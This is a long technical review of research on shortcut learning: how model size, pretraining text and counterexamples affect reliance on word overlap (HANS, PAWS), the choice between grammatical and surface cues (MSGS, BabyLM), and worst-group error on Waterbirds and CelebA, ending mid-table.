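They counted 727 pairs in MNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it. This is a looser count than McCoy's 261, but still less than 0.2% of the data. To test whether these pairs matter, they sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them from training, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than models without pretraining, which score about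 50%. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The large RoBERTa's accuracy fell slightly less than the others'.

Pretraining alone therefore didn't stop these models from relying on word overlap. It helped them learn from counterexamples during fine-tuning, and most of that benefit disappeared when there were too few counterexamples. Removing counterexamples lowers both their number and their share of the data, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

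The same idea explains the effect of longer training. BERT's standard accuracy stopped improving after about three passes through MNLI, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues tracked the high-overlap counterexamples in MNLI separately and found that BERT took more than 15 passes to fit them almost perfectly. If training stops when standard accuracy levels off, the model will not have learned much from these counterexamples.

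It may also explain why PAWS is so much harder. The Quora data contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, and the pattern is harder to learn. When the researchers trained models on about 12,000 pairs from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complicated grammar. For example, a model has to detect that swapping "poor" and "rich" changes the meaning of a question about what is classy for one group and trashy for the other.

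Another experiment supports this account. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora data together with other datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. The additional data mainly helped BERT learn from the counterexamples already in the Quora data. Removing 228 of those counterexamples brought accuracy back down to 38.2%. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI, one of the added datasets, lowered accuracy hardly more than removing random pairs from it.

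Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models' ability to learn more from rare examples comes from pretraining. They collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data and ranked them by probability using three GPT-2 language models. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted hidden words in the most and least probable fifths. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make prediction equally hard, so lower is better.

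| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT, large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa, base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa, large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The large models were only 4% to 8% better on probable sentences but 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues think that larger models can memorise more, which may help them learn many rare patterns, and that the models later use this ability on pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer.

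The experiment is suggestive at best. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a model that already scores 2.5 on easy sentences has little room to improve. The contrast is also missing at the smallest sizes, since perplexity fell by about 60% on probable sentences and 58% on improbable ones from the 4-million-parameter BERT to the next one up. An unusual Wikipedia sentence also differs from a training example that contradicts a shortcut. A direct test would vary the number of counterexamples for models of many sizes and measure how many each one needs. The removal experiment comes close, but it includes only a few models, and the large RoBERTa's small advantage is weak evidence for an effect of size.

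### How far the two papers disagree

Bandel and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Tu and colleagues, whom they describe as finding that model size helps only marginally. That description is accurate for PAWS but not for HANS, where Tu's team reported gains of 5 to 10 points from larger models and more pretraining text. The table shows the accuracies from Tu's team in per cent, averaged over five runs.

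| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base, no pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Going from base to large raised accuracy on HANS by 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. These gains can't be compared directly with the 71-point fall in HEUR, because the two papers measure different things. Tu and colleagues average over all of HANS, including the subsequence and clause pairs, on which their models did worse. Averaging also halves the apparent effect. If a model already gets the easy pairs right and gains 20 points on the hard ones, its average rises by 10 while its HEUR falls by 20. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned for up to 20 passes over the training data, which gave the base models time to catch up, whereas the 71-point fall was measured after one pass.

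The two teams got nearly identical results for RoBERTa on the word-overlap pairs in HANS. The base model averaged 88.5% in Tu's experiments and about 87.4% in Bandel's after six passes. Their results for base BERT differ more, at 75.8% and about 53%, though the longer training may account for some of the gap.

On PAWS, both teams found that a larger RoBERTa was little or no better. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Bandel and colleagues call the effect of size consistent, which fits HANS and ALSQA but is too strong for PAWS. They acknowledge that they studied only one shortcut and can't make broader claims about larger models.

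### Variation between runs and unnatural sentences

Two models with the same size and training data can rely on word overlap to very different degrees. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the base BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On simple reversals of subject and object, the range was 0% to 66%.

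A comparison based on one run of each size would therefore be nearly worthless. Bandel and colleagues used the median of six runs, which is more reliable. If all their models varied as much as this BERT did, such a median would typically be off by 5 or 6 points. After one pass, the large RoBERTa's lead of 72 points on examples where the shortcut fails is too big to be due to chance. Its lead of 16 points after six passes is less certain, and a change of two or three points on PAWS is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated error of 5 or 6 points may be too high for large models, since Tu's five runs of the large BERT varied much less on HANS than those of the base version.

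All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues expect more variation if someone repeats the pretraining too. Bandel and colleagues also had only one pretrained model of each kind and size, so six fine-tuning runs can't show whether the large RoBERTa is better because it is larger or because its pretraining run happened to go well. The similar result for BERT makes luck less likely.

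HANS sentences are also unlike ordinary text. Templates produce premises such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", which few people would write. A low score on HANS may therefore exaggerate how often the shortcut causes mistakes in practice. Larger models may score higher partly because they are better at reading strange sentences.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the pairs are natural. Many BERT runs classified "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model may also fall back on word overlap only when it can't interpret a difficult sentence, but that is still reliance on the shortcut. However, nobody has shown that the gap between base and large RoBERTa on HANS would be as large on natural sentences.

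### Prompted models

Later language models can do such tasks from instructions in a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Microsoft and Nvidia tested their 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on HANS this way. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison using Shortcut Suite, which tests six shortcuts, three of them from HANS.

It includes two families of open models from Meta that come in several sizes. One prompt gave the models only instructions, another added three solved examples from MNLI, and a third asked them to reason step by step. Each cell in the table shows accuracy in per cent on word-overlap pairs, first where the shortcut works and then where it fails. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.

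| Model | Instructions only | Three examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 76.9 / 40.0 | 66.5 / 75.3 | 71.2 / 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 97.5 / 48.5 | 59.7 / 74.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 84.3 / 89.2 | – | 63.5 / 96.1 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 94.3 / 96.8 | – | 79.2 / 99.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. For word overlap, this pattern is clear only in LLaMA2-Chat when it is given three examples. Its accuracy on the hard pairs then fell from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6% as model size increased. With instructions alone, accuracy on these pairs stayed at about 40% for all three sizes. In LLaMA3, the larger model did better on both kinds of pair.

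Even the drop to 3.6% may be due more to the prompt than to model size. The largest LLaMA2-Chat answered "entailment" almost every time, but so did ChatGLM3, which has only 6 billion parameters. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of examples. GPT-3.5 got 83.8% of the hard pairs right with no examples, 38.7% with examples from MNLI, and 90.3% with examples from the shortcut datasets themselves. A few ordinary examples can apparently trigger the shortcut even if nobody deliberately put one in the prompt.

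Most of the reversal disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat then got 69.7% of the hard pairs right and the smallest version 46.0%, though the middle-sized version scored slightly higher than both. Yuan and colleagues infer that larger models understand the sentences better but need a suitable prompt to use that understanding.

The other two shortcuts in HANS are better evidence for their conclusion. With instructions alone, LLaMA3's accuracy on the hard subsequence pairs fell from 48.3% at 8 billion parameters to 39.9% at 70 billion. On the hard clause pairs it fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, although standard accuracy rose from 62.2% to 74.5%. The larger model was thus better at identifying who did what to whom, but more likely to treat any clause in the premise as entailed. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger model still scored lower than the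 smaller one on subsequences (58.2% against 75.7%), but slightly higher on clauses.

The decline in reliance on word overlap therefore did not continue steadily into prompted models. It did continue in LLaMA3, whose 8-billion-parameter version already did well. GPT-4 rarely made this mistake, scoring 96.7% and 100.0% on the two kinds of overlap pair, but OpenAI hasn't published its size. On PAWS, size again made little difference. The three LLaMA2-Chat models scored 49.5%, 50.0% and 52.0% on it, but 61.6%, 73.8% and 71.7% on ordinary Quora pairs.

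There is also less reason to expect a steady trend in prompted models. The fine-tuned models improved by learning from counterexamples in MNLI, but a prompted model may never have trained on that task. Its answers depend on what it learned in pretraining and later chat training, both of which changed between LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. HANS has been public since 2019, so it may be in the training data of some of these models. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the largest models of 2026.

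## Pretraining text volume and the preference for grammar over surface cues

RoBERTa relied less on word overlap than BERT did. Its developers had pretrained it on about ten times as much text, but they had also changed other parts of BERT's training, so the comparison can't show whether the extra text was responsible. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained their own RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, three for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion words.

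They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes. In the fine-tuning data, a grammatical cue and a surface cue predicted the class equally well, so the cue a model adopted shows a preference it had before fine-tuning.

### A tie between two cues

The test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs four grammatical cues with five surface cues to make 20 tasks. The grammatical cues are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it contains a control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" is a control construction because Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who sleeps, but "Sue is likely to sleep" is not. The surface cues are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case.

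These simplified sentences show the task that pairs the main verb with the word "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats that ate mice are purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats that are eating mice purr | no | no | 0 |
| Test | Some cats that ate mice are purring | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | The cats that are eating mice purr | no | yes | 0 |

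Each sentence has one verb in "-ing", so to follow the grammatical cue a model has to work out which verb is the main one, not just detect the ending. A model that learned to detect "the" gets every training sentence right and every test sentence wrong. The real sentences are longer and odder ("These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase"). The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so memorising a template doesn't help.

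The linguistic bias score (LBS) is the correlation between a model's answers on the test and the grammatical cue:

LBS = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the sentences that the model correctly puts in class 1 and class 0. FP and FN count the sentences that it wrongly puts in class 1 and class 0. A model that always follows the grammar scores 1, and one that always follows the surface cue scores −1. If both classes are equally common in the test and in the model's answers, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of answers that follow the grammar. Following the grammar 75% of the time gives 0.5, and following it 10% of the time gives −0.8.

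A score near 0 is ambiguous, because a model that can't detect the grammatical cue and guesses would also score near 0. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran nine control tasks, in which only one cue predicted the class. Most models did almost perfectly on most of these, even after pretraining on 1 million words. The exceptions were adjectives and control constructions, which models needed about 100 million words to handle well. The researchers excluded a model's results on any pair of cues if the model scored below 0.7 on the control task for either cue.

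This is weaker evidence that a model represents a cue than reading the cue from a frozen network, because fine-tuning changes the whole model and may teach it the cue. But it shows that the models could learn the grammatical cue when no easier one was available.

### Breaking the tie

When the grammatical and surface cues predicted the labels equally well, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical cue with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface cue. The preference for grammar began to appear somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text, far more than the models needed to detect most of the grammatical cues.

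All-or-nothing ties could hide smaller differences between the other models. To find them, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the two cues disagree and the label follows the grammar. They call this inoculation. With 10,000 training sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 replacements. These shares are realistic, since counterexamples to word overlap are similarly rare in MNLI.

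| Pretraining text | Choice when the cues are tied | Tie-breaking share at which grammar takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | mixed, often grammar | already under way at 0% |

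More pretraining text therefore made models easier to turn away from the surface cue with counterexamples before it made them prefer grammar when the training data fit both equally well. This matters because real training data rarely fit both equally well. A model pretrained on 1 billion words may still prefer the surface cue, yet abandon it after a few dozen counterexamples.

### Differences between cues

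The averages combine very different results for different surface cues. The models relied little on sentence length, and most used the grammar instead even without tie-breaking examples. They relied most on title case, with the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" in between. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually chose the grammar over the presence of "the" without tie-breaking examples.

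The preference changed slowly when irregular verbs were paired with title case. Models pretrained on 1 million words never learned to use the verbs, although they stopped using title case once they had enough counterexamples. Models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words reliably switched to the verbs only when 1% of the training examples were counterexamples, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%.

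The amount of pretraining text a model needs before it prefers grammar to a surface cue therefore depends on the cue, so there is no single threshold. How much computation a cue takes to detect doesn't obviously predict which cues require more text, since detecting "the" at the start of a sentence and detecting capital letters both take very little.

### What else changed along with the text

Model size could explain some of the difference at the bottom of the range, because the 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters while all the others have 125 million. The researchers chose the smaller size to prevent overfitting. The 1-million-word models were also very poor language models, with a perplexity of at least 134, compared with about 11 for the 10-million-word models and 4 for the 1-billion-word ones.

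Training length also varied. The 10-million-word models trained for at most 10,000 to 31,000 steps, and the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models for at most 31,000 to 100,000. The best comparison is between 100 million and 1 billion words, because those models are the same size and two of the three in each group have a counterpart in the other with the same step limit and batch size. The 1-billion-word models needed a smaller share of tie-breaking examples, which is decent evidence that text volume has an effect.

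The evidence is weakest for RoBERTa-base, the model where the preference finally appears. It is a single model that another team trained on its own schedule, using news, web pages and stories in addition to Wikipedia and books. It has no more parameters than the 1-billion-word models, so model size can't explain its preference, but the kind of text or the length of training could.

### The BabyLM results

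Later models can be used to check whether text volume is decisive. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child encounters, either 10 million or 100 million words. Its 2023 edition used MSGS as a hidden test, which the organizers announced two weeks before the deadline. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on six of the tied tasks for BabyLM models, RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average across all six tasks and the scores on three of them.

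| Model | Pretraining text | Average LBS | Control or "the" | Main verb or "the" | Main verb or word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | 0.93 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | 0.46 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| OPT-125M, baseline | 100 million words | −0.39 | 0.35 | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.88 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
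| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | −0.51 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Llama 2 preferred surface cues on average, despite having about 560 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and training on far more text. ELC-BERT did better after training on 10 million words. The competition's main results list a positive MSGS score of 0.26 for Llama 2, but that average apparently includes the control tasks, which have no surface cue to resist. Including them can raise the average considerably, since *Mini Minds* (2023) reports scores above 0.9 for its small models on most control tasks and lower scores on the tied tasks.

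These results show that more text or more parameters don't always produce a preference for grammar. Text volume may still matter, because the best entries made up for their small corpora in other ways. ELC-BERT's training went through the 100 million words more than 450 times and the 10 million words more than 2,000 times. Contextualizer's training recombined passages from its corpus 40 times, which produced as many training examples as a corpus of 4 billion words. Both models also differ from the baselines in other respects. ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT, a design that *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) introduced for small corpora. LTG-BERT handles a word's content and its position separately, which might matter in a test with positional cues. But Boot-BERT, another entry with the same basic design, averaged −0.22, so neither the design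 nor long training guarantees the preference.

The scores are also unstable. RoBERTa-base got −0.95 on the task that pairs the main verb with "the", although it had usually followed the grammar in the 2020 tests with that surface cue. The organisers used different fine-tuning settings and removed sentences with words rare in the BabyLM text, and either change could have contributed. Scores on the six tasks range from nearly −1 to nearly 1, so their average is too crude to rank models that differ by a tenth of a point.

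The next edition no longer used MSGS. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance rose strongly with training compute, even though the amount of text was limited. However, the challenge's tests measure general language ability, not which of two cues a model prefers.

### Depth, width and the kind of text

A different test separates the effects of a model's depth (its number of layers) from those of its width (the amount of information each layer handles). In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) fine-tuned models to turn statements into questions. In the training examples, the first auxiliary verb in the statement is always the main one, as in "The dog is sleeping," which becomes "Is the dog sleeping?" A model could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. The two rules give different questions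 for "The dog that has barked is sleeping." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Is the dog that has barked sleeping?", while moving the first gives "Has the dog that barked is sleeping?"

Mueller and Linzen first tested public versions of T5, a model that turns one text into another, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to do better, but accuracy correlated only moderately with the number of parameters (a rank correlation of 0.58 for choosing the main auxiliary). Adding parameters through more layers helped much more than widening the model. On a common scale, the slope of accuracy against parameters was 0.70 for layers and 0.25 and 0.13 for two kinds of width.

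They then pretrained their own models on small corpora. The table shows how often the question began with the main auxiliary. The number of layers applies to each half of the model, the one that processes the input and the one that produces the output.

| Layers | Parameters | 5 million words of speech to children | 10 million words of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 million | 0.49 | 0.08 |
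| 4 | 46 million | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 8, narrow | 23 million | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 75 million | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 8, wide | 268 million | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 134 million | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Extra depth stopped helping after about eight layers, and the widest model did worse than one with a quarter as many parameters. The researchers pretrained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

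The kind of text made a larger difference. To choose the main auxiliary more than half the time, a model needed 5 million words of speech to children, 100 million words of general web text or Simple Wikipedia, or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained their models on Wikipedia and books, so the amounts they found may partly reflect that choice. Adding the speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia didn't help, and accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The speech made up less than 5% of the mixture, which may have been too little.

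Mueller and Linzen suggest that short sentences and a small vocabulary make structure easier to learn. But speech to children may not have this advantage everywhere. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi et al., 2026) cites two studies in which models trained on such speech failed to learn the structural rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza et al., 2026) tested models on four kinds of grammatical rule after training on 10 to 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech. The models did better than chance from 10 million words, but improved more slowly than children with more data. Adding biases inspired by human learning improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help on these four kinds of rule.

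The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five objectives and finds that only language modelling, which trains a model to predict text, consistently leads to structural rules. It also finds that parts of a network that follow the word-order rule can coexist with parts that follow the structural rule throughout training. The word-order parts disappear when the data include examples that fit only the structural rule. The grammatical rule may therefore already have been available in RoBERTa, which could explain why a few inoculating examples had such large effects.

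Yamaguchi and colleagues varied how many pretraining sentences reveal whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, while keeping the amount of text fixed. "Dogs on the donkey play" is one such sentence, because the verb agrees with "dogs" rather than "donkey". They trained small models on 50 million tokens in one language and then on 50 million tokens of English without these sentences. When the first language was also English, including revealing sentences in the first stage raised accuracy on a set of artificial test sentences from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. Even with English in both stages, the benefit vanished when the researchers gave the same words different codes in each stage. What the models had learned about structure was therefore tied to particular words,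 which may be one reason a general preference for grammar takes so much text to develop.

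## Small image datasets on which larger networks do worse

The language models that learned to prefer grammar had been trained on a lot of text before they encountered the shortcut. When networks learn mostly from a small, lopsided dataset, larger ones can make more shortcut errors. The best-known case comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), who studied two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Researchers still use both datasets as standard benchmarks, for example in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

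### Two datasets with few exceptions

The shortcut in Waterbirds is the background. In CelebA, as used here, a classifier predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The combinations of label and shortcut form four groups in each dataset. The counts below come from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Those for the two largest Waterbirds groups are rounded because versions of the dataset differ slightly.

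| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,100 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14% |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 1% |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. Gender alone is much less useful in CelebA, where only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both. But because blond hair is rarer among the men, a network gains accuracy by requiring stronger evidence of it for a man than for a woman.

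Worst-group error is the error rate in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(the model is wrong | the example is in g)

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of landbirds on land, 5% of waterbirds on water, 20% of landbirds on water and 45% of waterbirds on land. Weighted by the shares in the table, its average error is 0.73 + 1.1 + 0.8 + 0.45, or about 3%. Its worst-group error is 45%, almost as bad as guessing. The Waterbirds test set has half of each kind of bird on each background, so that error on the rare groups can be measured reliably. It includes 642 waterbirds on land, according to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024).

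### Error rates as the models grew

Sagawa and colleagues trained each model in two ways. In ordinary training, every image counted equally. In weighted training, they divided each image's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups counted equally and one waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as one landbird on land.

For CelebA, they used a small convolutional network, ResNet-10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, multiplied its output by a random matrix, and set negative results to zero. They trained only a final layer on the resulting features, and varied the model's size by changing the number of these features from 1 to 10,000.

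| Worst-group error | CelebA, best small model | CelebA, large models | Waterbirds, best small model | Waterbirds, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted training | 25.6% | over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Ordinary training | over 50% | over 50% | about 44% | about 44% |

The large models in the weighted row had zero training error, while the best small ones misclassified 12.4% of their worst training group on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Average test error fell as the models grew. In ordinary training, it was lowest in very large models, at 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds.

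Increasing model size removed the benefit of the extra weight but didn't worsen ordinary training, which already did badly at every size. On Waterbirds, the large models trained with weighting did about as badly as the models trained without it.

### Memorising the exceptions

A small model can't fit every training image, so if the exceptions to the shortcut carry extra weight, it gets a lower loss by using the intended cue. A large model can fit every image whichever cue it uses. Its loss is then close to zero in all four groups, and stays close to zero even when multiplied by 62. A large model could still use the intended cue and memorise the images where that cue fails, but the large CelebA networks fitted every blond man in the training data and misclassified most of the new ones.

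Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. The label y and the shortcut a are each 1 or −1, and they agree in most of the training data. Each example consists of

- x_core = y + random noise with variance σ²_core
- x_spu = a + random noise with variance σ²_spu
- x_noise = N random numbers unrelated to y or a

A linear classifier multiplies these numbers by its parameters, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. The N random numbers identify each example like a fingerprint. If N is much larger than the number of training examples, the fingerprints hardly overlap, so the classifier can memorise one example by adding a multiple of that example's fingerprint to its parameters. This corrects its answer on that example with almost no effect on any other.

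Many different parameter settings now fit all the training data. In this kind of classifier, long training by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, approaches the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters (among those that get every example right by a fixed margin). Each memorised example adds to that sum, so training favours the solution that memorises the fewest. For a solution that ignores the intended cue, it is possible to keep the sum down to

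‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min / σ²_noise

while every solution that ignores the shortcut has

‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n / σ²_noise

Here n_min is the number of exceptions, n is the number of training examples, σ²_noise is the overall strength of the fingerprint, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses the intended cue has to memorise the fixed share of all examples in which noise obscures that cue.

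In one of their simulations, for example, 300 of the 3,000 training examples are exceptions to the shortcut, and each cue is spread over 100 noisy measurements. The average of the intended cue's measurements has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, or roughly 480. The shortcut's average almost never has the wrong sign. So a model has to memorise about 300 examples if it uses the shortcut and at least 480 if it uses the intended cue. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for the largest ones.

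Whether size hurts depends on the share of majority examples and on the ratio σ²_core / σ²_spu, which measures how much cleaner the shortcut is than the intended cue. When the researchers made exceptions as common as other examples, the large models beat all the small ones. The small models also lost their advantage when the ratio fell below 1. Average error fell with size in every case.

The formal theorem shows that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a model without fingerprints stays below a quarter. It covers only extreme data, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples, whereas one in 20 examples in Waterbirds is an exception. The theoretical analysis also assumes that networks rely on the shortcut because it is less noisy than the intended cue. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that an intended cue could instead be accurate but complex.

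Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study a related case in which the intended cue is reliable but weaker than the shortcut. Without fingerprints, their classifier learned the shortcut first. Once it had fitted the majority, only the exceptions still produced a substantial loss, which pushed it to switch to the intended cue. With fingerprints, it never switched, because memorising the exceptions removed that pressure. They prove that a linear classifier in this setting ends up following the shortcut on almost all new examples, even in ordinary training.

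*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three of the channels to which the loss was most sensitive changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 points in the large groups and by up to 11.96 points in the small ones, while test accuracy in the small groups stayed fairly stable. We would expect this if a few channels store individual exceptions. But 11.96 points is only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and the network classified just 47.83% of that group correctly before any channels were switched off, so it is a poor example of a network that memorises everything.

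A different piece of theory helps explain why size made so little difference in ordinary training. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, start with linear regression on data in which only the intended cue determines the label. With enough examples and no penalty on large parameters, the regression on average learns nothing from the shortcut. A moderate penalty makes it use both cues, because sharing the work between correlated cues keeps the parameters small. They then prove that a very wide model with random features behaves like a linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody adds one. The size of this hidden penalty is

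λ = κ · D / n

where D is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, and κ a constant that depends on how the features bend their input. The width doesn't appear in the formula. Once the model is wide enough, more width leaves its reliance on the shortcut unchanged, but more data lowers the penalty. The result is for regression with fixed random features, so it applies more directly to the Waterbirds models than to networks that learn their own features.

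### Discarding data and limiting the fit

Removing majority examples helps, as expected if large models rely on the shortcut because exceptions are few. Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training images, about 5,500, and 4.6% of Waterbirds, just over 220. On the reduced data, larger models had lower average error and lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

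A large CelebA network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with weighting, at about the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%). The method raised average error, which was only 4.6% with ordinary training on all the data, and it requires someone to label the training images by group.

Discarding majority images works when weighting doesn't, even though both give the groups equal influence, because discarding removes most of the difficult majority images. Weighting leaves them all in place, and a large model that uses the intended cue still has to memorise them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) finds that discarding helps when the data have tails, as in a bell curve, but makes no difference when they are spread evenly between fixed limits. A larger sample from a bell curve contains more extreme examples,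 which can push the boundary between the classes towards the smaller group.

Strong regularisation can also make weighting work again. It penalises large parameters, which keeps a model from fitting every example, so the model still makes errors on the exceptions and their extra weight matters. Large weighted models trained with strong regularisation had a much lower worst-group error but a higher average error. On Waterbirds, larger models then seemed to do better than small ones, but on CelebA a small model was still the best. Regularisation without weighting didn't help.

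### Larger pretrained networks

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied only ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, though their results are often contrasted with those of Sagawa and colleagues. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, with and without pretraining, and trained every model until it had nearly stopped improving. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI. In CelebA, the models predicted blond hair or lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut for lipstick. In MNLI, a negation such as "never" suggests a contradiction.

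Model size made almost no difference to worst-group error without pretraining. Pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MNLI as they got larger, and about the same at every size on the two CelebA tasks. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. When Pham and colleagues added random features to a fixed ResNet-18, the error stayed near 50%, as in the earlier experiments.

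These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, partly because "larger" means different things in the two cases. Adding random features to a fixed network gives the final layer more room to memorise but no better information about birds. A larger pretrained network may recognise birds better, which in the simplified model means that the intended cue is less noisy and using it requires less memorisation. Larger pretrained networks can still do badly on the worst group, however. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group error of 60.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with 15.4% for a method that uses the group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

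In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) show how much the pretraining data matters. They took networks pretrained on either ImageNet or the much larger ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds with ordinary training.

| Network | Parameters | Worst-group error after ImageNet-21K | Worst-group error after ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 28.3% | 58.2% |
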